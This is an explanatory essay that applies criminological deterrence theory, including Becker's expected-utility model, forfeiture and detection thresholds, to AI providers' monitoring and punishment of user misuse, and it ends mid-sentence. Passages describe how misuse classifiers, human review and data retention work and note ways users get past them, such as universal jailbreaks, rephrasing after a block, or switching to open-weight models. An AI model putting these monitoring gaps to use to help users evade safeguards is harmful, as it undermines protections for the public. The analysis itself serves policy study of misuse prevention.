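# Certainty and severity of punishment as deterrents to AI misuse

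## Deterrence, and how AI companies watch for misuse

If a user asks an AI chatbot for help in making a dangerous pathogen spread more easily and an automated filter blocks the answer as unsafe, the provider (the company that runs the model and can monitor the accounts using it) still has a record of the attempt. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, automated systems review the exchange, a person looks at it where needed, and the company may suspend the account, investigate the user and, in egregious cases, notify the police, according to *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, normally erases a conversation from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it. If its safety systems have flagged a consumer's conversation as a breach of the rules, it keeps the text for up to two years and the scores from its automated checks for up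 to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and bioweapons in the summer of 2025, and that it answered (relayed in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons.

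Even a failed attempt, then, can lead to penalties for the user later, and that prospect may deter people from trying. Deterrence means discouraging an act through the consequences a person expects from it. Criminologists developed the idea for courts, prisons and police. AI providers also write rules, look for breaches and impose penalties, so the same concepts apply, though not always exactly.

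### Certainty, severity and celerity

Deterrence theory goes back to the eighteenth-century philosophers Cesare Beccaria, in Italy, and Jeremy Bentham, in England. As utilitarians, they justified punishment by the crimes it would prevent, and they assumed that would-be offenders weigh potential gains against potential losses. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, identifies three concepts that underlie theories of deterrence since then. Certainty is the probability that an offence leads to a sanction. Severity is how harsh the sanction is for the person who receives it. Celerity, or immediacy, is how soon the sanction follows the offence.

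Beccaria thought the certainty of punishment mattered most, writing that what curbs crime is "not the cruelty of punishments, but their infallibility". Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, has narrowed the claim to the certainty of apprehension, the first step toward punishment.

The narrowing is possible because certainty is really a chain of probabilities. In the courts the chain runs from arrest to conviction to sentence, each link conditional on the one before. For a ban, meaning a provider's closure of a user's account for breaking its rules, it looks roughly like this:

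certainty of a ban = P(flag) × P(reviewers confirm the breach, given a flag) × P(ban, given confirmation)

Suppose that misuse is flagged half the time, that half of those flags are confirmed, and that half of the confirmed cases lead to a ban. One offence in eight would then end in a ban. For a prosecution, once the flag is confirmed, the provider must identify the user and report the case, and a prosecutor must bring it. If each of these steps also happened half the time, one offence in 32 would reach a court. The certainty of punishment for misusing an AI model therefore differs by sanction, and harsher sanctions generally require more steps. Nagin adds that each stage imposes its own burdens on the offender, so equal increases in probability at two different stages need not deter equally.

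Celerity, the speed of punishment, is the least settled of the three concepts, even in theory. Anyone would rather pay a fine later than sooner, but Nagin points out that it isn't irrational to want to get other punishments over with. With AI models, a block comes within seconds and can be mistaken for a fast penalty, but it only denies the user an answer. A penalty such as a ban or an arrest may come much later, or never.

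Deterrence depends on what people believe. Perceived risk is a would-be offender's estimate of the chance of being caught, which may be far from the actual chance. A monitoring system that nobody has heard of deters no one, even if it catches people.

### Deterring, thwarting and removing

In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how a private conversation can become a criminal matter. The case also illustrates two kinds of deterrence. If other people read about the arrest and decide against planning violence with a chatbot, that is general deterrence, the effect of a threatened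 punishment on onlookers. If the arrest leads the woman to make no further threats, that is specific deterrence, the effect of punishment on the person punished. Nagin warns that the term "specific deterrence" implies that punishment has a chastening effect, which it may not have.

Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of a penalty after the act. OpenAI's public statement that it may suspend accounts and notify police is such a threat, whatever other purposes it has. Companies can also deter misuse by making it likely to fail, which is called deterrence by denial. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives an example. When an automated check on Fable 5 detected a request for risky biological work, the system passed the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Someone who expects only the weaker model's help may decide that the attempt is not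 worth the trouble.

The switch to a weaker model deters only people who know about it in advance, but a large part of its appeal is that it also obstructs people who don't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, says that for biological and chemical weapons the company relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans to create meaningful friction". OpenAI reasons that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one answer that slips through matters less than the accumulated obstruction.

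Incapacitation prevents further offences by removing the offender's ability to commit them, so it does not depend on the offender fearing punishment. Prisons do this by confining people, and AI providers do it on their own services by closing accounts. Closing an account incapacitates much less completely than imprisonment, because the user may still turn to a competitor or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Criminologists call such a move to another tool, target or method displacement.

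In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, the policy researchers Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages: someone gains a dangerous capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences. Blocking a model's outputs acts on the first stage, while revoking access and prosecuting the offender act on the last, partly to deter others. Anderljung and Hazell advise preferring measures at the later stages where those are enough, because restricting capabilities also hinders legitimate users. They make an exception where the potential harm is especially great or the later measures do not work well enough alone. A deadly pathogen fits the exception, since punishing its maker would not undo an epidemic. Anthropic accepted the trade-off when it first released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that many harmless users would lose out.

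### From a flag to a decision

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. It defines monitoring as detecting attempts to access dangerous capabilities and responding so that the person cannot use them to do severe harm. This definition describes a way to stop and remove people without mentioning fear, so any deterrence is an added benefit.

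Monitoring for misuse usually begins with a classifier, an automated system that flags or blocks requests and answers it rates as harmful. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a 2025 safety document for a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks, describes a two-tier system. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the answer to a category, which determines whether the user may see it. The categories range from general science through risky dual-use work, which is useful for both medicine and weapons, to weapons development. The checks cover the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

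A flag does not prove misuse. Anthropic sets its biology classifier to catch some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. More software, people, or both therefore review what has been flagged. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's trained staff read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case up for closer review.

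Some misuse cannot be detected from any single exchange. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. To detect such patterns, the company began in June 2026 to store all prompts and answers for its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers for whom it had previously stored nothing. Its staff cannot read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it if it is flagged, and a log they cannot alter records every access. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the same rule applies to Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, although some eligible business customers can temporarily opt out of storage.

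Those opt-outs are an interim step toward the scheme described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, under which a business can hold the monitoring data in its own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated flags go to the business's own staff, and nobody at Anthropic needs to review them. If an employee misuses a model at work, a colleague in the security department may therefore decide what happens next.

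Companies investigate serious cases further. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators reconstructing what a user was trying to do and how. Some of their leads come from intelligence partners or public sources rather than from a classifier. OpenAI reserves in-depth investigations for a limited set of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, and rates the risk against structured criteria.

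Attribution is the attempt to establish who is behind the activity, and Anthropic does this only "where the evidence allows". The name on an account may be false, or the user may have stolen the login. A provider can close an account without knowing who is using it, but the police have to identify a suspect before they can make an arrest.

Finally, the provider may close the accounts involved, report the case, or both. Anthropic also uses what it has learned to improve its classifiers. The design of this process doesn't show how often it catches a determined misuser.

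### What can happen to the user

The possible consequences run from a moment's annoyance to prison. In rough order of severity:

1. Refusal. The model declines, or a classifier blocks the answer or hands the request to a weaker model. OpenAI also makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk.
2. Warning. The provider tells the user that a request broke the rules.
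3. Suspension. The user loses access for a time.
4. Ban. The provider closes the account for good. OpenAI may also close the same person's other accounts and try to stop new ones, and it lets users appeal.
5. Sharing with other companies. The provider passes on what it has learned, so that others can look out for the same person or method.
6. Referral. The provider reports the user to the police or another public authority.
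7. Prosecution. The state brings charges, and the decision is no longer the provider's.

EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* reports that OpenAI may warn users who request child sexual abuse material or temporarily suspend their accounts, and that repeated violations may lead to permanent removal.

Companies can skip steps on the list, and most cases end well before the most severe one. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user. It notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, a standard it applies flexibly because people may not state a target, a weapon and a date. This judgment can be very hard. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence and did not tell the police. In February 2026 the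 account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Cheon and colleagues, who recount the case, also read the public policies of six large American AI companies and found that none disclosed the specific facts that trigger a referral, which leaves users little information for estimating the risk of one.

### Who minds being detected

Providers rely on detection to protect the public even when their filters fail. In the ChatGPT agent document, OpenAI considers the risk that someone will find a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards in all cases. It judges the remaining risk acceptable for several reasons, including that it may ban users who seek dangerous biological content and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

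That reason can be read in two ways. It may mean that OpenAI will find such users and cut them off in time, which depends on how good the monitoring is and whether those users can go elsewhere. It may also mean that fewer people will try, which depends on who they are. A curious student or a fraudster with a business to protect may well care about losing an account, and more about a visit from the police. But a policy built on detection assumes that people mind being detected, and that is most doubtful for someone who expects to die in the attack, or for an official whose own government ordered the work and will not hand him over.

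## How the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty enter the decision

Economists model the decision to commit a crime as a sum in which the threat of punishment is one of several terms. The sum shows what must be true of offenders for certainty to matter more than severity, and what could still deter someone who does not fear punishment.

### Becker's model

The standard model comes from a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. The model assumes no special psychology of criminals. In it, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Expected utility is the average of the values the person places on the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

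In Becker's model, offenders keep the gain even if punished. Fare dodgers do too, since an inspector can fine them but can't take back the ride. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out how often Munich's transport authority should check tickets. A passenger who thinks only of money is indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check, multiplied by the fine, equals the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, say, this happens when one trip in 20 is checked.

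Let B be the gain, F the penalty and p the chance of being caught. For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome:

value of offending = B − pF

Suppose that the benefit of an offence, B, is 100, the penalty, F, is 500 and the chance of being caught, p, is 0.1. The offence is then worth 100 − 50 = 50. Doubling either the penalty or the chance of being caught reduces this to zero, because p and F enter only as a product. The two must be compared using equal proportional changes. As Polinsky and Shavell (1999) explain in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, one extra unit of prison could mean an hour or a year, so comparing it with one extra percentage point of risk would be meaningless.

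The expected punishment is the chance of being punished multiplied by the size of the penalty, so neither deters without the other. Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, give the example of a crime with a 40% chance of arrest, a 50% chance of conviction after arrest and a ten-year sentence. The expected punishment is two years in prison, but it would be zero if any of the three numbers were zero.

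Becker knew that people with experience of the courts did not give the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty equal weight. He quotes the British lawyer Lord Shawcross, who held that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment". In Becker's model, that belief oddly implies that offenders have what economists call a preference for risk. A 10% chance of losing 500 and a 20% chance of losing 250 carry the same average loss, so someone who is deterred more by the second must prefer the smaller chance of the heavier penalty.

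The general condition is that a proportional rise in p deters more than the same rise in F only if

[U(Y) − U(Y − F)] / F > U′(Y − F)

Here Y is what the offender makes from the offence, U is the utility of a given amount, and U′ is the slope of U, the extra utility from one more unit. The left side is the average slope across the range that the penalty takes away, and the right side is the slope at the bottom of that range. The average can be steeper than the slope at the bottom only if the curve gets steeper as the offender gets richer, which is what a taste for risk means. A risk-averse person's curve flattens, and a harsher penalty would deter that person more.

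Becker accepted the implication. He added that if offenders like risk, then at the margin they earn less on average than they could in safer legal work. He also noted that if offenders were risk neutral, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily, since police and courts cost money. An AI provider couldn't copy that policy, because it can't make its penalties as large as it likes.

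*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* argues that the greater weight researchers find for certainty may be an artifact of how they set up their statistics. It also quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years. Tullock is right about an offender who is risk-neutral, keeps the gain even if caught, and cares as much about the tenth year in prison as the first. Real offenders may differ from that description in several ways, including a taste for risk.

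### Distant years and the cost of an arrest

One alternative is that offenders discount the future. A year in prison that begins nine years from now weighs less on most people than one that begins tomorrow. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that for someone who discounts at 10% a year, doubling a five-year sentence makes it only 62% worse. In another of their examples, each year in prison carries 10 units of disutility, the offender discounts at 25% a year, and there is a 50% chance of a ten-year sentence. The expected disutility is 22.32. Lengthening the sentence by a fifth raises it only to 23.28, because the two added years are so far off, while raising the chance of the sentence by a fifth raises it to 26.78.

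Raising the chance of punishment also deters more than lengthening the sentence by the same proportion if the start of a sentence is the worst part. Humiliation and violence may come early, and the stigma may attach to having been in prison at all rather than to the number of years. Suppose the first year has a disutility of 200 and each later year 10, and an offender faces a 50% chance of a ten-year sentence. Polinsky and Shavell find that making the sentence a fifth longer raises the expected disutility from 145 to 155, while making punishment a fifth more likely raises it to 174.

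Severity can also matter more than certainty, since some people may find each year in prison harder to bear than the last. If the burden is the square of the number of years, making the sentence a fifth longer raises the expected burden from 50 to 72, while making punishment a fifth more likely raises it only to 60. So the theory doesn't establish that certainty matters more, because the answer depends on how people experience the particular punishment. For a ban from an AI service, discounting probably matters a good deal, because a one-year ban and a permanent one look much alike to someone who wants the tool this month.

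Another explanation is that some of the cost comes before any court is involved. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* lists shame, embarrassment and stigma among the consequences that the law does not impose, and notes that people differ in how they regard being arrested, tried or convicted. If S is the social cost of an arrest, then

expected cost = P(arrest) × [S + P(conviction, given arrest) × F]

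If the chance of arrest is 10%, arrest brings a social loss of 200, and half of those arrested are convicted and given a sentence equivalent to a loss of 600, the expected loss is 0.1 × (200 + 0.5 × 600) = 50. Doubling the sentence raises it to 80. Doubling the chance of arrest raises it to 100, because the expected social loss doubles too. This fits Nagin's narrower claim that apprehension is what deters. The same reasoning would apply to a referral, since a graduate student could lose a laboratory post after a visit from the police, long before a prosecutor decided whether to bring charges.

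### When being caught forfeits the gain

The explanations so far leave the gain in the offender's hands. Many offenders lose it. Klick and Mungan (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences*, add this to Becker's model with one extra term, α, the share of the gain that an offender loses when caught:

value of offending = B − pαB − pF

If α is 0, this is Becker's version. A thief who takes cash can spend it at once, so α is low. It is higher for jewellery, because the thief has to find a buyer first and the police may catch the thief before then.

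Research on aircraft hijacking uses the case in which α is 1 and the offender loses everything:

value of trying = (1 − p)B − pF

*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) says a hijacking is more likely when the chance of success times the benefits exceeds the chance of failure times the resulting harm to the hijacker. Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* gives an example. In 1971 a hijacker known as D. B. Cooper parachuted out of an airliner with $200,000 and got away. Seventeen people then tried the same thing, and the authorities captured or killed all of them, so they lost the ransom as well as suffering the penalty.

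With the same numbers as before, a gain of 100, a penalty of 500 and a 10% chance of being caught, the value of trying is 90 − 50 = 40. Doubling the penalty lowers it to 90 − 100 = −10. Doubling the chance of being caught lowers it to 80 − 100 = −20. Doubling the chance of being caught now deters more than doubling the penalty, even though this offender is risk neutral, does not discount the future and feels no shame.

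The reason is that a higher penalty raises only the expected penalty, pF. A higher chance of being caught raises that too, and also raises the expected loss of the gain, pB. For equal proportional changes:

effect of certainty / effect of severity = p(B + F) / pF = (B + F) / F

Here the ratio is 600/500, or 1.2, which matches the drops of 60 and 50 in the example. The ratio grows as the penalty shrinks relative to the gain, reaching 2 with a penalty of 100 and 11 with a penalty of 10. This is the main reason to expect the criminologists' finding to apply to AI providers, whose penalties are mild compared with those of a criminal court.

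Klick and Mungan prove that even some risk-averse offenders will respond more to certainty than to severity once forfeiture is possible. They concede that this depends partly on how severity is defined. If it includes the lost gain as well as the penalty (B + F), the advantage of certainty disappears, but they reply that scholars don't normally use the word that way. Separating the gain from the penalty is also practical for AI misuse, because a provider has some control over the penalty and much less over how badly a user wants the result.

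How much of the gains from misuse a user loses depends largely on when the provider acts. If the provider blocks the request, the user gets nothing, but if it bans the user a week after the model gave a useful answer, the user still has the answer. A fraudster banned that late loses future income but keeps what victims have already paid.

Klick and Mungan also consider crimes that fail before they are finished. They find that the possibility of failure gives certainty an advantage over severity only if the chance of success falls as the chance of punishment rises. They think it usually does, because extra police catch more people in the act. At an AI provider, the two chances are closely linked when the same classifier both blocks a request and flags the account, but much less so when reviewers find misuse only by going through stored conversations.

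### How much certainty is enough

A would-be offender doesn't choose between crime and nothing. Becker compares the offence with the person's other options, so let A be the value of the best of them. The offender is indifferent when

(1 − p)B − pF = A

and solving for p gives the chance of being caught above which trying is no longer worthwhile:

p* = (B − A) / (B + F)

None of these works is about AI. This section applies the formula to AI misuse, using invented numbers to show how it behaves. Let B be what a user gains if they get the model's help and nobody stops them. B stays at 100. Let A be what they could get from their best alternative, which might be a textbook, a different model or an ordinary life.

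| Penalty (F) | p* if A = 0 | p* if A = 30 | p* if A = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

With A at 30, a user who counts the penalty as a loss of 500 gives up once the chance of being caught passes about 12%. A user who doesn't fear punishment at all gives up only when that chance reaches 70%. Increasing the penalty has no effect on this second user, so only a very high chance of being caught can deter them.

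The first column has a published counterpart in arms control. Avenhaus models a state deciding whether to break a treaty, and finds that it complies if the chance of detection exceeds d/(b + d), where d is the gain from undetected cheating and b the loss if inspectors find out. This is B/(B + F) in the notation used here. Avenhaus then adds false alarms, which make honesty worth less, so the chance of detection must be higher to deter cheating. Suppose that harmless users face a 10% risk of a wrongful flag, with a loss of 50 if it happens. With A otherwise zero and F at 500, the threshold rises only from 16.7% to 17.5%. It would rise further if innocent users were treated more harshly.

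A larger penalty lowers the chance of being caught needed to deter misuse. However, *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) concludes from a model of this problem that severe penalties deter only if the monitor is committed to gathering information, so a provider may not be able to announce harsh consequences and then watch less closely. If a company said it would report people to the police and then cut its review staff, the threat would work only if users didn't notice the cuts.

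Even 70% may be too hopeful for the user without fear. The formula assumes that being caught closes off the other route as well. Suppose instead that a banned user can simply turn to it afterwards. The threshold becomes

p* = (B − A) / (B − A + F)

The chance of being caught that would deter a user who dreads the penalty is still about 12%, compared with 100% for a user who doesn't dread it. If failure has no consequences and the alternative will still be available, the second user may as well try the better tool first. Detection might still stop this user, but the prospect of it would not deter them unless trying took effort or revealed the plan.

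Keeping part of the gain has a similar effect. If a caught user keeps half the gain, the threshold for the fearless user is 70/50, or 1.4, which no probability can reach. People who fear punishment may still want the result enough to risk it. With a gain of 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold for the user who dreads a penalty of 500 is 95%.

A better alternative, on the other hand, makes people easier to deter (see the last column of the table). The benefit to the public depends on what that alternative is. A user who gives up and goes back to work is no longer a danger, but one who moves to an open-weight model may be as dangerous as before. How often attackers switch methods is an empirical question.

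### Risk over many attempts

OpenAI expects that someone building a biological weapon would need help many times over. If each request carries an independent chance p of being caught, the chance of being caught at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each request has a 5% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one of 20 is caught is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This is the chance to compare with the thresholds in the table if the project pays off only once every request has got through. Three requests would be enough to deter the user who fears the penalty, whose threshold is 12%, but it would take 24 to deter the user who doesn't, whose threshold is 70%. In theory, a weak monitor can therefore deter long projects.

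Providers don't necessarily ban people at the first flag. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns and finally bans the user if they continue. If each request has a 5% chance of being flagged and a ban takes three flags, the chance of a ban within 20 requests is about 8%, compared with 64% if one flag were enough. This leniency protects innocent users from the classifier's mistakes, but it also lets people who misuse the model make more requests before they are banned.

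The 64% also depends on a strong assumption, that the chance of being caught on one request is independent of the others. A user who finds a jailbreak that reliably gets past the classifier may run no more risk by making 20 requests than by making one. In the extreme case, where the monitor always detects the method used by one user in 20 and never detects the others, the chance of being caught stays at 5% however many requests a user makes. The risk per request may instead rise as a user makes more of them, if reviewers look at the whole account and see a pattern. The 64% is best read as an illustration of how quickly small risks can add up.

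### What the model leaves out

Landes defines p in these formulas as perceived risk, as do Dugan and colleagues, who had no direct data on hijackers' beliefs and had to assume that hijackers knew roughly what they faced. Offenders also learn, and Avenhaus remarks that Munich's habitual fare dodgers often recognised inspectors before the inspectors could check any tickets.

Not everyone weighs the chance and size of a penalty before acting. Most people would not help to start an epidemic even if they had no chance of being caught, and others act on impulse or while seriously mentally ill. Mental illness doesn't necessarily make a person impossible to deter, though. Landes expected that if mentally ill hijackers were harder to deter, the share of hijackers caught in the United States who were sent to mental institutions would rise after 1972, when capture became almost certain. The share fell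 from 15 of 60 to 2 of 12, although twelve people are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

The model also assumes that whoever makes the decision bears the penalty. A government that orders an operation may value the result highly but bear little of the penalty, which falls on the employee who carries it out.

Suicidal attackers are the hardest to describe with the formula. Dugan and colleagues point out that the hijackers of September 11, 2001 seemed largely indifferent to the personal consequences that criminologists usually measure. American aviation authorities defined a successful hijacking as one in which the hijacker reaches a destination and is not immediately killed or arrested, so those hijackings count as unsuccessful although the attackers achieved their own aim. The formula can describe them only if p means the chance that someone stops the attack in time and their own deaths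 don't count as a penalty. Even then, the value they placed on success would be a guess.

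## What studies of crime show about certainty and severity

In theory, either certainty or severity can deter more, depending on what offenders are like. Criminologists have therefore studied how crime changes when one of the two changes. Most have concluded that certainty matters more, but their evidence covers only part of what "certainty" means.

### Which kind of certainty

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Nagin found the evidence for certainty far more consistent than the evidence for severity. Almost all of the evidence for certainty concerns the chance of being caught, so he narrowed the principle to the certainty of apprehension, the first step toward punishment.

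Doubling the arrest rate for burglary would raise the chance of punishment as much as doubling the conviction rate of those arrested, but there is good evidence only that more arrests would reduce burglary. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Department of Justice's National Institute of Justice, says there is no evidence that making conviction or imprisonment more likely adds to deterrence. This is a gap in the research more than a finding that convictions don't matter. Nagin points out that the studies of policing and of perceived risk do not address policies that make prison mandatory after an arrest.

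For an AI provider, the nearest equivalent of an arrest is a user learning that the company has caught them. A provider that flags more misuse without telling users has therefore not raised the kind of certainty that the evidence links to deterrence.

The case for certainty used to rest on weaker studies. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers compared American states and found less crime where a larger share of crimes led to prison, but no consistent link with the length of sentences. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, explain why this proved little. A crime wave can overwhelm police and courts, so high crime can cause low certainty as well as result from it. Mistakes in counting crimes also create a false link. Suppose two states each have 1,000 burglaries and send 100 burglars to prison, but one of them records only 500 of the burglaries. That state appears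 to have half the crime and twice the certainty, 20% against 10%, although the states are identical. Later researchers have looked for events that changed certainty or severity for reasons unrelated to the crime rate.

### Longer sentences

Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two convictions for certain serious or violent felonies faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, compared people with two such convictions to people who had been tried twice for such crimes but were convicted of a lesser offence the second time. The groups were similar in age, race and time served. The arrest rate was about 20% lower among those with two such convictions.

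That is a small effect for such a severe threatened punishment, and Helland and Tabarrok's estimates suggest that the extra imprisonment cost far more than the avoided crimes were worth. The effect may also be smaller than it looks. Roodman (2017) reanalysed the data in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and found that the effect was almost entirely limited to drug crimes. He thinks that initial differences between the two groups could explain it.

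Other increases in severity had no visible effect. Under Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records, who faced much longer sentences than under state law. Raphael and Ludwig compared homicide arrests of adults in Richmond with those of juveniles, and the city's gun homicides with those in cities with similar past trends. They found no sign that the longer sentences deterred anyone.

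Punishment suddenly becomes more severe when young offenders reach the age at which adult courts take over their cases. Lee and McCrary studied 64,073 people in Florida who were first arrested before the age of 17, and looked for an abrupt fall in offending at 18. They estimated a tiny fall that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the chance of another arrest within 30 days was 17.9% for people arrested just before their 18th birthday and 8.4% for those arrested just after it. Roodman attributes this difference to incapacitation, because the adult system held people for longer.

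Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young men to check whether the teenagers knew that the penalties had changed. On reaching the age of majority, the men raised their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car by an average of 5.2 percentage points, but Hjalmarsson found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. This also supports Nagin's narrower principle, because the men expected a higher chance of jail, which comes after arrest.

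The best evidence that longer sentences deter crime comes from Italy. In 2006 overcrowding led the government to cut most prisoners' sentences by up to three years. Anyone who committed another crime within five years would serve the cancelled time on top of the new sentence. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova found that each extra month of cancelled time lowered the chance of a return to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, or about two points for a year. Roodman doubts that the threat explains the whole effect, because prisoners with more cancelled time had also just spent less time in prison, and prison itself may make people more likely to reoffend.

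Nagin interprets the studies as evidence that longer sentences have diminishing returns. For example, a town might have 100 robberies a month if robbers never went to prison, and 60 if they received five-year sentences. If every year of the sentence deterred equally, a sixth year would prevent eight more robberies a month. If the early years deterred more, the first might prevent 16 and the sixth fewer than two. Nagin thinks the second case is closer to reality, so lengthening an already long sentence deters little or no additional crime.

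AI providers' own penalties are short and mild, so the research on long sentences doesn't show that providers can ignore severity. Moving from no penalty to a suspension that people mind could deter a good deal of misuse.

A provider can't assume that a suspended user will come back reformed. Nagin and two colleagues reviewed research on people who had served time and concluded that, compared with milder sanctions, prison either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it. Prison may have this effect for reasons that don't apply to account suspensions, such as contact with other criminals.

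### More police on the street

Researchers have found clearer effects when the number of police changes. In Washington, the terrorism alert level rose from "elevated" to "high" and back four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Klick and Tabarrok used these changes as a natural experiment because they had nothing to do with local crime. Police presence reportedly rose by half during the high alerts, and crime around the National Mall fell by a statistically significant amount.

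Randomised trials support the same conclusion. Crime clusters in small areas. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd randomly assigned some of these "hot spots" to receive about twice as much patrolling as the others, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Braga later reviewed nine evaluations of hot-spot policing, and seven reported significant reductions.

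The evaluations found no substantial shift of crime to neighbouring streets, and some of those streets became safer too. This result may not carry over to AI, because a user who wants to avoid one company's monitoring can easily switch to a rival's chatbot, while a robber who avoids a patrolled corner has to find another with suitable victims and an escape route.

An increase in certainty must also be real for its effect to last. Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967 made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08% alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries fell noticeably, especially on weekend nights, but the gain had largely faded within a few years. Ross, who studied the law, suspected that the publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of being caught, and that they gradually learned how low it was. In 1970, police gave one breath test for every two million miles driven.

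### Guards and detectives

Nagin distinguishes two ways police can deter crime. As "sentinels", they discourage offenders by being present where a crime might happen. As "apprehension agents", they catch people who have already offended, and the prospect of being caught discourages others. He considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence from policing. There is limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters crime, as opposed to incapacitating those caught. Responding faster to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, probably because most people call well after the offender has fled. Better detective work probably also adds little to the risk of being caught.

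A ban that follows a review of stored conversations resembles detective work, because the provider discovers the misuse after the user has received the answer. A classifier that blocks the answer acts before the user gets it, as a sentinel would. But a police officer deters robbers by being visible, and users can't see a classifier until it blocks something, so on a first attempt it works more like a locked door. After a request is blocked, the user knows that requests are being monitored and may give up, which is the sentinel effect. Or the user may rephrase the request, having learned a little about where the limits are.

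If Nagin's ranking carries over to AI, blocks and warnings that users can see should deter more misuse than bans weeks later. But the ranking doesn't establish that fear of punishment is what deters people. A robber who notices an officer on the corner expects to be arrested and also expects the robbery to fail. The patrol studies measure the combined effect of both expectations, so they support deterrence by denial as much as deterrence by punishment.

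Nagin also warns against judging sentinels by arrest figures. Arrests per crime measure the risk of the crimes people committed, but not of the opportunities they passed up because the risk looked too high. A provider's count of banned accounts has the same limitation. A fall in bans could mean that fewer people are attempting misuse or that the provider is catching fewer of those who do.

### Consequences that hurt, and come quickly

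The certainty of being caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski tested this with 198 people on probation in New Jersey who owed money to the courts and seemed able to pay. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first received the usual treatment from probation officers. The second received a formal notice threatening jail for non-payment, which courts there had seldom used for that purpose. The third received the same notice, plus 15 hours a week of community service and help finding work.

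Of those who received the usual treatment, 13% paid in full, compared with 39% of those who got only the notice and 34% of those who also got the extra measures. The difference between the last two groups was small enough to be chance. The researchers called the result "the miracle of the cells". Nagin points out that they did not call it the miracle of certainty, and concludes that a penalty need not be draconian but must be severe enough to matter, as a few days in jail evidently was. When an AI provider reliably closes accounts that users can replace in minutes, the penalty is certain but lacks that severity.

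The best-known test of swift punishment was in Hawaii. Judge Steven Alm's probationers often missed or failed as many as ten drug tests before anyone told the court. Under his programme, HOPE, a judge warned each person that every violation would bring an immediate, brief stay in jail. Probationers phoned a hotline every morning to find out whether they had a drug test that day. Most of those who broke the rules had a hearing within 72 hours.

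Hawken and Kleiman ran a randomised trial with 493 people. After a year, those in HOPE had failed far fewer drug tests (13%, against 46% on ordinary probation) and had spent about half as many days behind bars, even though the programme jailed people more readily. The US Department of Justice then funded trials of similar programmes in five other places. Roodman's review gives the results:

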